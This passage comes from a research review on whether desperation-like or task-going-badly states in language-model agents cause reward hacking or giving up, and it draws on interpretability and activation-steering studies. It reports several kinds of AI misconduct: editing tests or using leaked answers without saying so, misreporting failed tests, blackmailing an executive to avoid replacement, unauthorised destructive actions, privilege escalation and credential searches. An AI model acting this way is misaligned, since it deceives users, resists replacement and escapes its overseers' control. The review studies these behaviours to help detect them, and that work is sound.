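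Igbinedion and colleagues attribute the worry to poor estimates of length. Models that expressed it overestimated their token use by about 24%, while the others underestimated theirs by 19%. But the researchers asked for these estimates after the models had answered, so the estimates might have been justifications for stopping.

They also trained GPT-OSS-20B on correct solutions that contained no such worry. On five-disk puzzles, a size left out of the training, detected anxiety fell from 28% to 12% and accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. Training on all correct solutions, including the worried ones, lowered accuracy to 47%. The worried solutions were also much longer, so removing them changed the length of the training solutions as well as their tone.

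*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that could free up space by summarizing their own history. When warned that their context window was nearly full, GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly summarized and carried on, while Claude Opus 5.5 mostly wrapped up and gave an answer. Wrapping up is sensible when a model has no way to free up space, but Opus could have summarized and continued.

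Devoto and colleagues use "context anxiety" differently, to mean summarizing long before it is necessary. Their standard prompt told models to consider summarizing only once the context window was 85% full. Without that instruction, Kimi's median first summary came at 29% of a 128,000-token window instead of about 84%, and Opus's came at 16%. They measured timing rather than expressions of worry. They suggest that training may be responsible, since Kimi's developers penalized overly long runs.

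Training can also change when an agent quits. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained on example runs with different length limits. Agents trained with the shortest limit gave up too soon, while those trained with the longest kept revising work that was already good enough. On one text-editor task, an agent trained with a medium limit succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts, while the agent trained with the longest limit succeeded in 3 of 8 and took nearly twice as many steps.

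### Does frustration make agents quit?

None of the studies that use the words "anxiety", "defeatism" or "helplessness" tested for the emotional cause these words suggest. The closest evidence comes from a joint exercise by government AI institutes, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. One anonymized model, Model F, quit in about 40% of its failed runs, while Model E quit in under 10%. Model F's failures also contained emotional language such as "officially give up". However, the two models differ in many ways, and Model F's training could have produced both the language and the quitting.

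Another problem is that "I give up" both expresses frustration and announces the decision to stop, so a judge who scores that message for frustration is partly scoring the outcome. The frustration scale used by Soligo and colleagues counts expressions of futility and phrases such as "I don't know what else to try". It could be useful if judges applied it only to messages written well before the agent stopped.

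Experiments that alter an agent's state have so far produced little evidence about quitting. When Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected Gemma 3's answers, the model had the option to quit, but almost all of the increase in misconduct came from reading a forbidden answer key. Steering can shorten an agent's honest effort, but that does not by itself show that the agent has given up.

A proper test would start by pairing solvable tasks with impossible versions of them, as Liu and colleagues did. An agent that quit more often only on the impossible versions would be showing good judgment, just as people often do well to let go of a goal they cannot reach. The solvable tasks should let researchers measure how much work is left when the agent stops. *Push Your Agent* (2026) does this by asking for a stated number of items and using an external check to count the valid ones.

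As with cheating, researchers would then restart copies of an agent from the same point. Some copies would get rejection and others neutral feedback of equal length, which would leave them the same space in their windows. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses survival analysis to study when agents fail, and the same method would suit quitting. It estimates the chance $h_t$ that an agent stops at turn $t$, given that it has kept working until then:

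$$\log \frac{h_t}{1-h_t} = a_t + bF_t + cW_t + dP_t + eS_{t-1}$$

$F_t$ is the number of failures so far, $W_t$ is the space left in the window, $P_t$ is the agent's estimate of its chance of success, and $S_{t-1}$ is a measure of frustration on the previous turn. A positive $e$ would mean that frustration predicts quitting even among agents with equal failures, space and expectations. Researchers should also fit the model without $P_t$, because frustration might work by making the agent more pessimistic, and holding pessimism constant would hide that effect.

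To test whether a frustration-like state causes an agent to give up, researchers would steer the state up and down, with random directions as a control, and see whether the agent's willingness to continue changes. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) measures this willingness with an "indifference point", the value of abandoning a goal at which an agent is equally likely to persist or switch. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro had about the same bias towards persisting as people, while other models' biases ranged from one extreme to the other.

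Such an experiment would have to count honest reports, false claims of success, silent stops and cheating separately. If frustration made agents cheat when they would otherwise have quit, the quitting rate would fall even though frustration was having a large effect.

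## The desperation representation in Claude models

Some of the main evidence that a frustration-like state can make a model cheat comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions internally. The researchers tracked a direction for desperation while the model failed at a coding task. Steering the model along that direction made it cheat more often. But when Anthropic looked at a different kind of misconduct, destructive actions, in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, steering towards frustration made such actions less likely and steering towards peaceful emotions made them more likely.

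### Building the emotion directions

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy" and "brooding", and asked Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters experiencing each one. They then extracted a direction for each emotion from the model's activations on these stories. The stories were openly about feelings, unlike those used to find the task-badness direction. A story about a desperate character usually also describes a desperate situation, such as a closing deadline or a lack of options, so the desperation direction may represent both the feeling and the situation.

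Each direction responded most strongly to passages about the matching emotion across a large and varied collection of documents. To check that the directions did not respond only to emotional wording, the researchers varied only the dose in a message from a user who said they had taken the painkiller Tylenol and asked for advice. As the stated dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" reading just before the model's reply rose and the "calm" reading fell.

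The directions also affect what the model chooses. When offered pairs drawn from 64 activities, some appealing and some repugnant, Sonnet 4.5 tended to prefer activities that activated positive emotions. Steering it towards an emotion while it read an option changed how much it preferred that option.

Anthropic traces the directions mainly to pretraining, when a model learns to predict human-written text. A model needs some representation of desperation to predict what a desperate character will do next. Later training teaches the model to play an assistant, and Anthropic suggests that the model uses the same representations to predict how the assistant would react. In Sonnet 4.5, this later training also made the directions for "gloomy" and "reflective" activate more strongly, and those for more intense emotions, such as "exasperated", activate less strongly.

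### The summing task

In one coding test, Sonnet 4.5 had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The desperation reading was low during its first attempt, which was correct but too slow, and rose after each failure. The model then noticed that the lists in the tests all shared a mathematical property that allowed a much faster method. The reading spiked as the model considered using this shortcut and subsided once the shortcut passed the tests.

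Evenly spaced numbers show how such a shortcut can work. If a list has $n$ evenly spaced numbers, its sum depends only on the first and last:

$$S = \frac{n\,(a_1 + a_n)}{2}$$

For the list 3, 5, 7, 9, the formula gives 4 × (3 + 9) / 2 = 24, which is correct. It also gives 24 for the list 3, 5, 8, 9, whose real sum is 25. A function that used this formula would be fast because it would not have to read the whole list. It would pass any test of evenly spaced lists and fail on most others, which makes it a reward hack.

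The reading rises and falls as a frustration account would predict, but this is a single run. Without runs in which the model failed without cheating, there is no way to tell whether the reading predicts cheating. The reading might also follow the text of the run, in which failed tests pile up before the model succeeds.

The steering experiments are stronger evidence. On a set of similar impossible tasks, steering towards desperation or away from calm increased reward hacking, while steering towards calm reduced it. The opposite effects of steering towards and away from calm suggest that steering did not simply disrupt the model.

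### Blackmail

Anthropic ran the same kind of experiment on a scenario with no failed task. The model played Alex, an AI email assistant at a fictional company. From the emails, it learned that the company was about to replace it with another AI system and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair, which it could use as leverage to avoid being replaced. The researchers used an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released model rarely resorts to blackmail.

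The desperation reading first rose while the model processed desperate emails from other people, including one in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair quiet. It then rose during the model's own reasoning and spiked as the model noted that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail. The reading returned to normal once the model went back to ordinary emails.

Without steering, this version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering towards desperation raised the rate, and steering towards calm lowered it. Steering away from calm produced some extreme replies, such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

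Steering the model moderately toward anger increased blackmail, but steering it strongly led it to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. A researcher who counted only blackmail could mistake the lower count under strong steering for an improvement.

Steering the model away from nervousness also increased blackmail, and Anthropic suggests this was because the model had become less hesitant. Since desperation made blackmail more likely but nervousness seems to have made it less likely, reducing every negative emotion at once could have mixed results.

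### Composed cheating and visible outbursts

In the coding tests, adding desperation increased cheating as much as removing calm did, but the two changes could affect the model's writing differently. With less calm, the model's output included text in capitals ("WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."), questions about whether it was supposed to cheat, and celebration when the tests passed. Its reasoning sometimes stayed methodical and showed no emotion when desperation was added.

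One possible explanation is that the two directions represent different kinds of thing. Calm is largely a manner, and stories about calm characters probably contain a lot of even, unhurried language, so subtracting that direction would make the model's writing less even. Desperation has more to do with a situation in which the stakes are high and the good options have run out. People and fictional characters in that position can plan quite coldly, so adding desperation might change which options the model is willing to take without changing its tone.

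Training could also contribute, though both explanations are conjectures. Training a model to write as a steady, helpful assistant may separate its tone from whatever drives its choices, and Sonnet 4.5's training weakened some of its more intense emotions.

A judge that graded only the text would have missed the desperation in some of these runs. But the researchers induced that desperation themselves, so the runs don't show that a model is in a desperate state every time it cheats while sounding calm.

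### Repeated failure in Claude Mythos Preview

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and testing, Anthropic says that the readings for desperation and frustration rose when the model kept failing at a task. This often happened while the model was repeating the same reasoning, and the emotion frequently showed in its text too. In some cases, the readings rose before reward hacking or other undesirable behavior. Anthropic does not report how often they rose without any misconduct, so it is unclear how well the readings predict misconduct.

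One of the two runs that Anthropic describes in detail involved an algebraic inequality that could not be proved. The model soon noted that the problem was underspecified but tried to prove the inequality anyway. Its desperation reading climbed and stayed high while it repeatedly wrote that it was stuck, claimed to give up and then carried on. The reading dropped when the model settled on proving only a trivial case, with the free variables set to zero. The model reworked this approach 56 times, and the reading spiked again when the model briefly questioned whether the approach would work. By the end, the readings for "hopeful" and "satisfied" had risen, and the model confidently presented an incorrect proof.

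In this run, the reading fell when the model found an easier goal and rose when that goal looked doubtful, so it seems to have tracked the model's prospects of finishing rather than just the number of failures. The run also ended badly while the model's readings were positive.

In the other run, where a broken tool never returned any output, the frustration reading peaked early, as the first dozen commands failed, while the desperation reading rose gradually over hundreds of attempts. The model tried increasingly strange ways to get its output back, including writing it into filenames and sending it out through DNS. It still ended with an apology rather than a made-up answer, so a high desperation reading can last through a very long run without leading to a false claim of success.

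The card also describes a rare fault that Anthropic calls "answer thrashing", in which the model means to write one answer but keeps writing another. Across 40 examples, the readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped at the first wrong answer, stayed high until the model recovered, then returned to normal. The readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" did the reverse. The model usually recovered, but it occasionally gave up and submitted something like an empty list. This is one of the few sets of emotion readings recorded in episodes that can end in task abandonment. Anthropic averaged the readings over the examples, so the results do not show whether the model gave up more often when the readings were higher.

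### Positive emotions and destructive actions

Another part of the Mythos Preview card covers actions that are hard to undo and that the user has not authorized, such as deleting files without being asked, overwriting another developer's work, or changing a live database in response to a simple question. Anthropic studied these actions in an earlier version of the model, where they were more common.

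The researchers collected real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive. They cut each transcript off just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there many times, with and without steering. They tested a large panel of directions, and three groups had reliable effects:

- Steering towards positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model less likely to stop and think, and more likely to act destructively.
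- Steering towards frustration and paranoia made it think more and act destructively less often.
- Steering towards traits such as "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" had the same effect as steering towards frustration and paranoia.

Readings from unsteered sessions matched this pattern. The researchers compared the steps before a destructive action with those before a harmless pause for thought in otherwise similar transcripts. On average, readings for positive emotions were higher before the destructive actions, and readings for negative emotions and careful traits were lower.

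Anthropic found the effect of positive emotions somewhat unexpected. It suggests that negative emotions make the model ruminate, as they do in people, which gives it time to notice the risk. The results for the careful traits support this explanation, because these traits also made the model think more before acting, even though they are not negative emotions.

These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that distress leads to misconduct and calm prevents it. "Peaceful" and "relaxed" are close to "calm", which reduced both cheating and blackmail in Sonnet 4.5. The two models may differ, but the kind of misconduct may also matter. A model often issues a destructive command because it fails to stop and think, so anything that makes it reflect should make such commands less likely. To cheat on the summing task, however, the model had to notice a pattern in the tests and work out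 how to exploit it, and blackmail also takes planning. Steering that makes a model search harder for a way out could therefore reduce careless damage but increase deliberate cheating. To test this, researchers would have to steer one model with the same directions on both kinds of task.

Some of Mythos Preview's other misconduct also looks more like excitement than distress. An early version needed to edit files it had no permission to change, and after a long search it found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into short descriptions, which at this point in the run suggested growing excitement, with phrases such as "OH WAIT - even better!". The tool can invent details, so this is weak evidence about the model's state.

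In a different session, the model reported that it lacked the credentials it needed, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the computer's memory for the credentials. A pattern that Anthropic associates with persisting after failure appeared after each error, while another, associated with finding something valuable, grew stronger as the model made progress. Anthropic speculates that the drive to achieve the user's goal outweighed the model's assessment of the risk.

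The card also compares the finished model with its pretrained version. Post-training increased cheating on tasks and overeager behavior more than other kinds of misconduct. But when both versions processed matching text, their emotion readings were mostly similar. Anthropic traced some of the changes in behavior to training data that had rewarded closely related actions. Stronger emotional reactions are therefore an unlikely explanation for the increase in cheating, although the same reading could affect behavior more after post-training than before. Anthropic found that the effects of individual patterns often changed during training.

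### Later Claude models

Anthropic continued to monitor emotions in later models, but its system cards contain no new test of whether desperation causes cheating. Most of the new evidence is about when distress appears.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a judge model classified the model as frustrated in 22% of its training episodes, compared with 18% for its predecessor. In one episode, the model repeatedly announced a final decision about which network addresses its code should accept, changed its mind each time and eventually swore at itself. Such outbursts became less common as training went on. Anthropic had not penalized the model for expressing frustration, so it believes the frustration itself decreased and the model did not just learn to hide it.

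The next model, Claude Mythos 5, had more of these outbursts but less of the anxious uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model and Claude Fable 5, a version of it with more safeguards, describes the development of a safeguard that deliberately altered the model's abilities while it ran. Early prototypes made its reasoning fail repeatedly, and the model then showed apparent distress. This accidental test suggests that failure can produce distress even when the tasks have not become harder.

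For most of Mythos 5's later training, Anthropic also checked every transcript with probes, detectors based on patterns in the model's activations. A probe for boredom turned up a case of reward hacking in which a coding agent found the finished solution to its task in the project's history, used it and didn't mention it in its final report. Nothing in the task forbade looking there. This one case is no evidence that boredom causes cheating, but it shows that a probe for desperation might miss cheating that another emotion probe could find.

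Two other cases concern giving up. In one, a user asked the model to search a collection of papers exhaustively. The model searched once, declared that there was nothing relevant and stopped with 2.43 million tokens left. A newer version of the translation tool translated the model's activations into text about a budget that was about to run out, although the model never mentioned this. In the other case, a probe for resignation flagged a very long session of code optimization. At the points where the model decided to wind down, the tool produced phrases about being tired and likely to make mistakes.

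The false worry about the budget resembles the "context anxiety" that Cognition noticed in Sonnet 4.5. That model's desperation reading also rose during a coding session when the model registered how many tokens it had used. But Anthropic warns that the translation tool can produce descriptions that don't reflect the model's reasoning. These cases also didn't involve steering, so they don't establish that the worry or the "fatigue" made the model stop.

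According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, only around 1% of the distress that Mythos 5.1 expressed in training came from broken or impossible tasks. The rest came from tasks that were hard or whose answers were hard to verify. Responses in which the model was very unsure and kept changing its answer were three to five times as likely to express distress as other responses. Most experiments on frustration and cheating use impossible tasks, which account for very little of the distress this model expressed in training.

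A model that shows little distress may still cut corners. Mythos 5.1 was among the least distressed models that Anthropic compared, but in a test where the answer to a coding task had leaked into its workspace, it used the answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did so more often, although it scored better than Mythos 5.1 on apparent wellbeing and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes its emotional tone as neutral to mildly positive. This comparison suggests that distress explains little of the difference between the two models, but they differ in many other ways, so distress could still affect how often a single model cuts corners.

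Claude models seldom express negative emotion in ordinary use. Anthropic found such expressions in about 0.7% of Mythos 5.1's coding sessions, always after the model had failed at something.

### What the readings and the steering can establish

Anthropic describes the emotion readings as mostly "local", meaning that they represent the emotion most relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write, rather than a lasting mood. When Sonnet 4.5 writes a story, the readings follow the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's own at the end. In the blackmail scenario, the desperation reading rose first on other people's emails and later on the model's own reasoning. According to the Opus 4.8 card, the readings also respond to surface wording.

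A rising desperation reading during a failed task may therefore partly reflect the error messages and complaints accumulating in the transcript. Such a local reading is a poor basis for claims about how the model has felt over a whole session. However, the record of past failures stays in the context window, so it can evoke desperation again at each new step, and even if the representation is strongly active only when the model makes a decision, it could still affect that decision.

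The strength of the steering is a more serious problem. In its Mythos Preview experiments, Anthropic added the direction at every token, whereas its natural level rises and falls. The Opus 4.8 card shows how steering can mislead. The researchers were studying the model's awareness of being tested, not its emotions, and they subtracted directions at 10% of the typical length of an activation, which was enough to lower the quality of the model's output. Subtracting control directions with no relevant meaning, such as the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station", also increased misconduct, though by less than subtracting the directions under study.

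Steering a model towards different emotions can also disrupt it to different degrees. A separate study, *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steered a model along a line from joy to anger. Three raters who did not know the direction of steering agreed that the tone had shifted as intended. The model's text stayed fluent when steered towards joy but turned into garbled profanity when steered towards anger. When steering towards anger and joy affects misconduct differently, some of the difference may therefore come from damage to the model's general ability.

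Stronger steering does not always produce more of the same behavior. In the Mythos Preview session with the missing credentials, Anthropic steered the model along a pattern for unsafe code, and steering in either direction reduced the search for credentials. When the pattern was strengthened, the model recognized the danger and refused. When it was weakened, the model never considered looking in memory and worked by ordinary means. The effects of strong steering are therefore an unreliable guide to the effect of a small natural change in the same pattern.

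The Sonnet 4.5 results withstand some of this criticism. Cheating rose or fell depending on how the model was steered, and the model could still cheat methodically while steered towards desperation, so it was not simply incoherent. The finding about positive emotions in Mythos Preview has further support, because readings from unsteered sessions agreed with the steering results.

Finally, all the evidence on Claude comes from Anthropic, which trained the models, built the directions, wrote or chose the scenarios and did the steering. A quirk in its method could therefore recur across studies, and outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments without access to the models' activations. However, Anthropic has also published a result that complicates its earlier account, the one about peaceful emotions.

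The little outside evidence is mixed. The joy and anger experiment supports the claim that emotion directions can change what a model writes, but it did not test misconduct. Jhaveri and colleagues found that steering Gemma 3 towards desperation had about the same effect on misconduct as steering it in a random direction. The effect of desperation on cheating in Sonnet 4.5 may therefore depend on the model, the task or how the researchers built the direction.

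## A representation of a task going badly in three open models

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so outside researchers can read and alter its activations, which they cannot do with Claude. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Google's Gemma-4-31B. Qwen is the strongest case for their account. It codes well for its size, and according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* it beats a much larger predecessor on the major coding benchmarks. Gemma-4-31B is the largest of the four sizes listed in Google's *Gemma 4*.

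The researchers adapted Anthropic's method of building directions from stories, looking for a representation of a task going badly instead of an emotion. In Qwen, activation along this direction rose before the agent cheated, and steering against it made cheating much rarer. The other two models fit this pattern less well.

### Building the direction

The 1,774 stories cover 50 everyday tasks, including reviving a sourdough starter, repairing a leak behind a bathroom wall and recovering data from a corrupted backup. In each story, someone is partway through one of these tasks, and none of the stories involves cheating. When the task is going badly, attempts fail in ways the person did not predict, fixes break something else, and the remaining work grows. When it is going well, most attempts do what the person expected and the remaining work shrinks.

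The stories read like a careful log of the work. In one, a programmer's patch stops a crash but makes a different set of tests time out, and they still time out after the programmer removes the patch. In the matching story, the programmer corrects some file paths, deletes an unused import and sees every test pass. Although the stories are written in this style, the direction overlaps with directions for negative emotions.

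After subtracting one average from the other, the researchers removed the patterns that explained half of the variation in a set of neutral dialogues. They did this to strip out grammar and general content, but it barely changed how well the direction sorted new stories. They then chose the layer in each model where the sorting worked best, which was layer 51 in Qwen, 16 in GPT-OSS and 40 in Gemma.

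The researchers varied the numbers in a fixed sentence. The reading rose with the number of failed fixes, but showed no comparable rise with the number of seconds a test run took. It levelled off at about the tenth failure, so it is not simply a count of failures. It may still respond to the wording, since a sentence about a tenth failed fix describes a worse situation than one about a first, regardless of who is doing the work.

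The task-badness direction also made Qwen more likely to write words for attempting and being unable, along with "worse" and a sad-face symbol, and less likely to write words such as "ready" and "finished". A desperation direction in the same model favoured words for panic and helplessness. The task-badness direction therefore seems to represent the state of the work more than the feelings of the person doing it.

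### The course of a run in Qwen

The main comparison used 48 runs in which Qwen cheated on an impossible ImpossibleBench task, 48 in which it failed without cheating, and 20 on a solvable version. The researchers lined up the cheating runs at the first edit to a test file. The honest runs had no such edit, so the researchers lined them up at the turn where a typical cheating run made its first one.

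Over the ten turns before the cheat, the average reading rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length. In the honest runs it rose by 0.2 points over the matching turns. The two groups separated about five turns before the cheat. The reading peaked at 6.5% just after the edit, while Qwen was reasoning about changing a file it had been told to leave alone. By the last three turns of the cheating runs, it had fallen to 0.8%, close to the level in the solvable runs. The honest runs ended at 5.6%.

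Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues describe this fall as relief. They worry that rewarding such cheats in training could make accumulated pressure more likely to lead to cheating. But once the agent has edited the test, the test passes, and the transcript describes a task that has gone well. A purely factual measure of how badly the task was going would therefore fall too. The fall does suggest that Qwen's activations represent the cheat as a solution to the task rather than as another failure.

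The rise before the cheat can also be explained in more than one way, partly because of how the researchers aligned the runs. Suppose Qwen usually reviews its failed fixes just before it decides to edit the test. In the cheating runs, these reviews would fall just before the point of alignment and raise the average, while in the honest runs similar reviews would be scattered over many turns and mostly average out. Some of the rise could then come from the reasoning that leads to the cheat rather than from a state that was already there. This explains the gap five turns earlier less well, unless Qwen was already reasoning about the edit by then.

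The change in the reading within a run was more informative than its level. In 85% of the cheating runs, the reading was higher in the three turns before the cheat than it had been ten to twenty turns earlier, and by the time of the cheat, the reading in a typical run was higher than in 95% of its earlier turns. When a cheating run and an honest run are picked at random, the cheating run has the larger rise 77% of the time. But 73% of the honest runs also reached the level at which the others cheated at some point, so no fixed level marks a cheat. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues interpret task badness as a pressure that makes cheating more likely without triggering it.

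Qwen showed a similar rise on the programming problems with the forbidden zzz function. These problems have honest solutions, so the pattern also occurs without contradictory tests. But Qwen cheated in only five of those runs.

Readings also climb during failing runs in other models and with other directions. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, also from stories. They followed three smaller models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) through two coding tasks that no honest program could pass. A direction for fear rose during the run in all three. Other readings went up and down with the cycle of work. In Llama, for instance, a direction for accepting shortcuts was high when the agent ran the tests and low when it wrote code. These curves average over all runs, whether or not the agent cheated,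 so they support the claim that distress-like readings build up with failure but don't show what that buildup leads to. The Qwen experiment adds a comparison with honest failures.

### Steering Qwen

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues steered Qwen at layer 51, on the tokens the agent itself produced. Qwen cheated in 97% of unsteered runs on the first astropy task, which left almost no room for an increase, so they tested the effect of adding task badness on a second astropy task, where the rate was 41%.

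| Push along task badness | First task: runs with a cheat | Second task: runs with a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | |
| −0.375 | 10% | |
| −0.25 | 39% | |
| −0.125 | 83% | |
| None | 97% | 41% |
| +0.125 | | 75% |
| +0.25 | | 87% |

A random direction at −0.25 did not change the cheating rate on the first task, while desperation and other separately built directions lowered it less than task badness did. The rate also changed steadily from dose to dose, which is hard to explain by chance. Something along the task badness direction affects whether Qwen cheats, at least when the dose is large.

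Qwen recognized that the tests were impossible to satisfy at every steering dose between −0.25 and +0.25, but the dose affected how long it kept trying honest fixes. In the runs at −0.25 where Qwen still cheated, it first edited the test at a median of turn 62 instead of 45. In the other runs at that dose, it kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the submission limit. At +0.25, Qwen stopped trying honest fixes sooner and its writing became more resigned, with remarks such as "I've been going in circles". Its method of cheating did not change.

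Steering delays cheating and every run has a limit, so some of the drop from 97% to 39% may reflect cheating that would have happened after the limit. An experiment with a higher limit could show how much.

The value of the steered behavior is also debatable. When it was not cheating, Qwen at −0.25 mentioned the contradiction in 99% of its replies to a rejection, but it kept submitting fixes that could not work instead of stopping. This is more honest than editing the test, but about as useful to the user. The same persistence might be quite valuable on a hard but solvable task.

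Adding task badness made Qwen abandon honest work earlier, as a frustration account of task abandonment would predict. But on these tasks Qwen usually abandoned honest work in order to cheat, so the experiment does not show whether adding task badness would make an agent quit when no cheat was available.

### When the agent stops noticing failure

At −0.5, where cheating stopped, Qwen often wrote that the failing test had passed, even right after a message reporting a failure. In the test output, a dot stands for a pass and an F for a failure. In one reply, Qwen went through this output and cited the F at position 20 as confirmation that the test had passed.

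The problem starts before that dose. In runs without a cheat, the model pointed out the contradictory tests in 99% of its replies to a rejection at −0.25, 54% at −0.375 and 10% at −0.5. An agent that believes it has passed has no reason to cheat, so confusion accounts for much of the final drop in cheating, from 39% to zero. The results at −0.25 and weaker doses are much better evidence that the state itself matters.

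Ordinary tests would have missed this failure. At −0.5, Qwen lost 5.8 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 3.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its scores for following instructions and for declining unanswerable questions held steady. It also solved the sound version of the astropy task in all 20 attempts. But an agent that has solved a task is right to believe that the test has passed, so detecting an agent that no longer notices failures requires a task where the failures continue.

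Strong pushes in the other direction instead sometimes made the model keep generating text past the time limit. This happened in between 4% and 13% of requests at +0.375 and in about 20% at +0.5.

*The Value Axis* reports something similar from a smaller model. When Jiang and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards "on the right track" while it solved mathematics problems, it went back to correct itself less often and was more likely to say that a half-finished solution would turn out right. The direction they used is almost unrelated to task badness, but in both experiments a push towards "going well" weakened the model's criticism of its own work. If an agent relies on some sense that things are going wrong to correct itself, removing that sense will also remove some of the corrections. Qwen also began to misreport failed tests when the researchers steered it strongly against desperation, which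 raises the same concern.

### Where the pattern breaks

In GPT-OSS, the direction measured failure only at the boundary between turns, so the researchers took readings at the start of each turn. On the zzz problems, they compared 14 runs with cheating, 40 honest failures and 46 successes. Readings in the cheating runs were high throughout and did not rise before the cheat. They were just as high in the honest failures. This may be because GPT-OSS makes almost continuous tool calls with little reasoning in between, while Qwen reasons at length, but no experiment has tested this explanation.

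Steering gave mixed results in the two models:

| Model and task | Stronger subtraction | Weaker subtraction | Unsteered | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, zzz problem | 4.0% (−0.10) | 11.1% (−0.05) | 18.7% | 16.5% (+0.05) |
| Gemma, ImpossibleBench | 20% (−0.12) | 31% (−0.06) | 42% | 56% (+0.06) |
| Gemma, CheatBench | not tested | 32% (−0.06) | 35% | 43% (+0.06) |

Subtracting the task-badness representation reduced cheating in GPT-OSS, but adding it did not increase cheating. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the state had little room to rise because it was already high in failing runs.

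The random controls are a bigger difficulty. Steering along one random direction left GPT-OSS's cheating rate at 18.7%, but steering along the other cut it to 1 run in 146, a larger reduction than task badness achieved. With the second direction, the model wrote three times as much and solved the problem honestly in 60% of runs, so it seems to have cheated less because it thought for longer and found the answer. By the criteria the researchers had set in advance, the effect in GPT-OSS was not specific to task badness. Steering along task badness also changed how the model reasoned. On a test of following instructions, GPT-OSS ran out of space before answering 84 of 541 prompts when unsteered, 22 at −0.10 and 147 at +0.05. A change in reasoning could therefore explain some of the reduction in cheating, without any change in anything like pressure.

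Gemma's results are closer to Qwen's on ImpossibleBench. Its cheating runs had higher readings at the cheat than its honest failures, though the gap was smaller than in Qwen. The reading did not fall afterwards, but these runs ended soon after the cheat, so it had little time to. Steering could both raise and lower the cheating rate. With only 44 to 60 runs at each dose, the increase from 42% to 56% could be due to chance, but the trend across all the doses is very unlikely to be. The control was also stricter than usual. Because a model's activations vary more along some directions than others, the researchers scaled the random push to be as large relative to natural variation as the push along task badness. The random push made no significant difference.

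The pattern did not hold on CheatBench, where Gemma had to write a document for a client and submit it to a reviewer that never accepted it. Every review showed the location of a competitor's version, and opening that file counted as cheating. Across 115 runs, the reading distinguished the 43 cheating runs from the others only at the point of cheating, where it may reflect the rejection Gemma had just received. Steering had no clear effect in either direction.

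The researchers explain this by suggesting that task badness drives only deliberate cheating. The instructions did not forbid opening the file, and Gemma's reasoning gave little sign that it considered this wrong. Phan and colleagues deliberately leave the rule unstated in CheatBench because people seldom list every dishonest way of doing a job, and because an explicit ban would make it a test of instruction-following.

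The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the result, and other explanations are possible. Most of the cheating agents opened the file after no more than one rejection, so little failure had accumulated. If Gemma opens the file because the review has just shown where it is, its state may have little effect on that choice. The steering test was also weaker than the one on ImpossibleBench, where the dose that produced a clear difference from the unsteered rate was −0.12. On CheatBench, the researchers went no further than −0.06.

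Explicitly banning use of the file would help to decide between these explanations. If only deliberate cheating depends on task badness, steering should start to affect cheating once Gemma is told that the file is off limits. Phan and colleagues found that reminders to do one's own work can greatly reduce cheating, so the experiment would need many runs to produce enough cheats to compare.

### Natural changes and steering doses

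Steering at 0.25 moves Qwen's activation by 25% of its length, about eleven times the average natural rise of 2.3 points before a cheat. A rough calculation shows what this could mean for ordinary runs. On the second astropy task, a push of 12.5% raised cheating by 34 percentage points, from 41% to 75%. If the effect were proportional to the size of the push, the natural rise would add

$$34 \times \frac{2.3}{12.5} \approx 6$$

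percentage points. The weakest push on the first task, which lowered cheating by 14 points, gives an estimate of about 3. Even the whole distance between the reading at the end of a cheating run, when the tests pass, and the reading at the moment of the cheat is only about 5 points. By the first calculation, that would be worth some 14 percentage points of cheating. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues likewise conclude that natural variation along this direction probably accounts for only part of the cheating that occurs without steering.

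These estimates could be too low because the researchers steered at a single layer, whereas the natural difference between cheating and honest runs appears across many of the middle and later layers. They could also be too high, because steering acts on every token the agent writes from the first turn, while the natural rise comes late in the run, and because a small push may have a less than proportional effect.

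*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) measured the effect of natural-sized changes on two simple language tasks. The researchers gave a Llama model examples of English words with Spanish translations, but shuffled the translations so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Steering with a direction built from correct examples restored the right answers, but that direction was 26 times as long as the natural change in the model's activations between shuffled and correctly matched examples. On a similar task, in which a Qwen model changed verbs from present to past tense, the direction was 77 times as long as the natural change.

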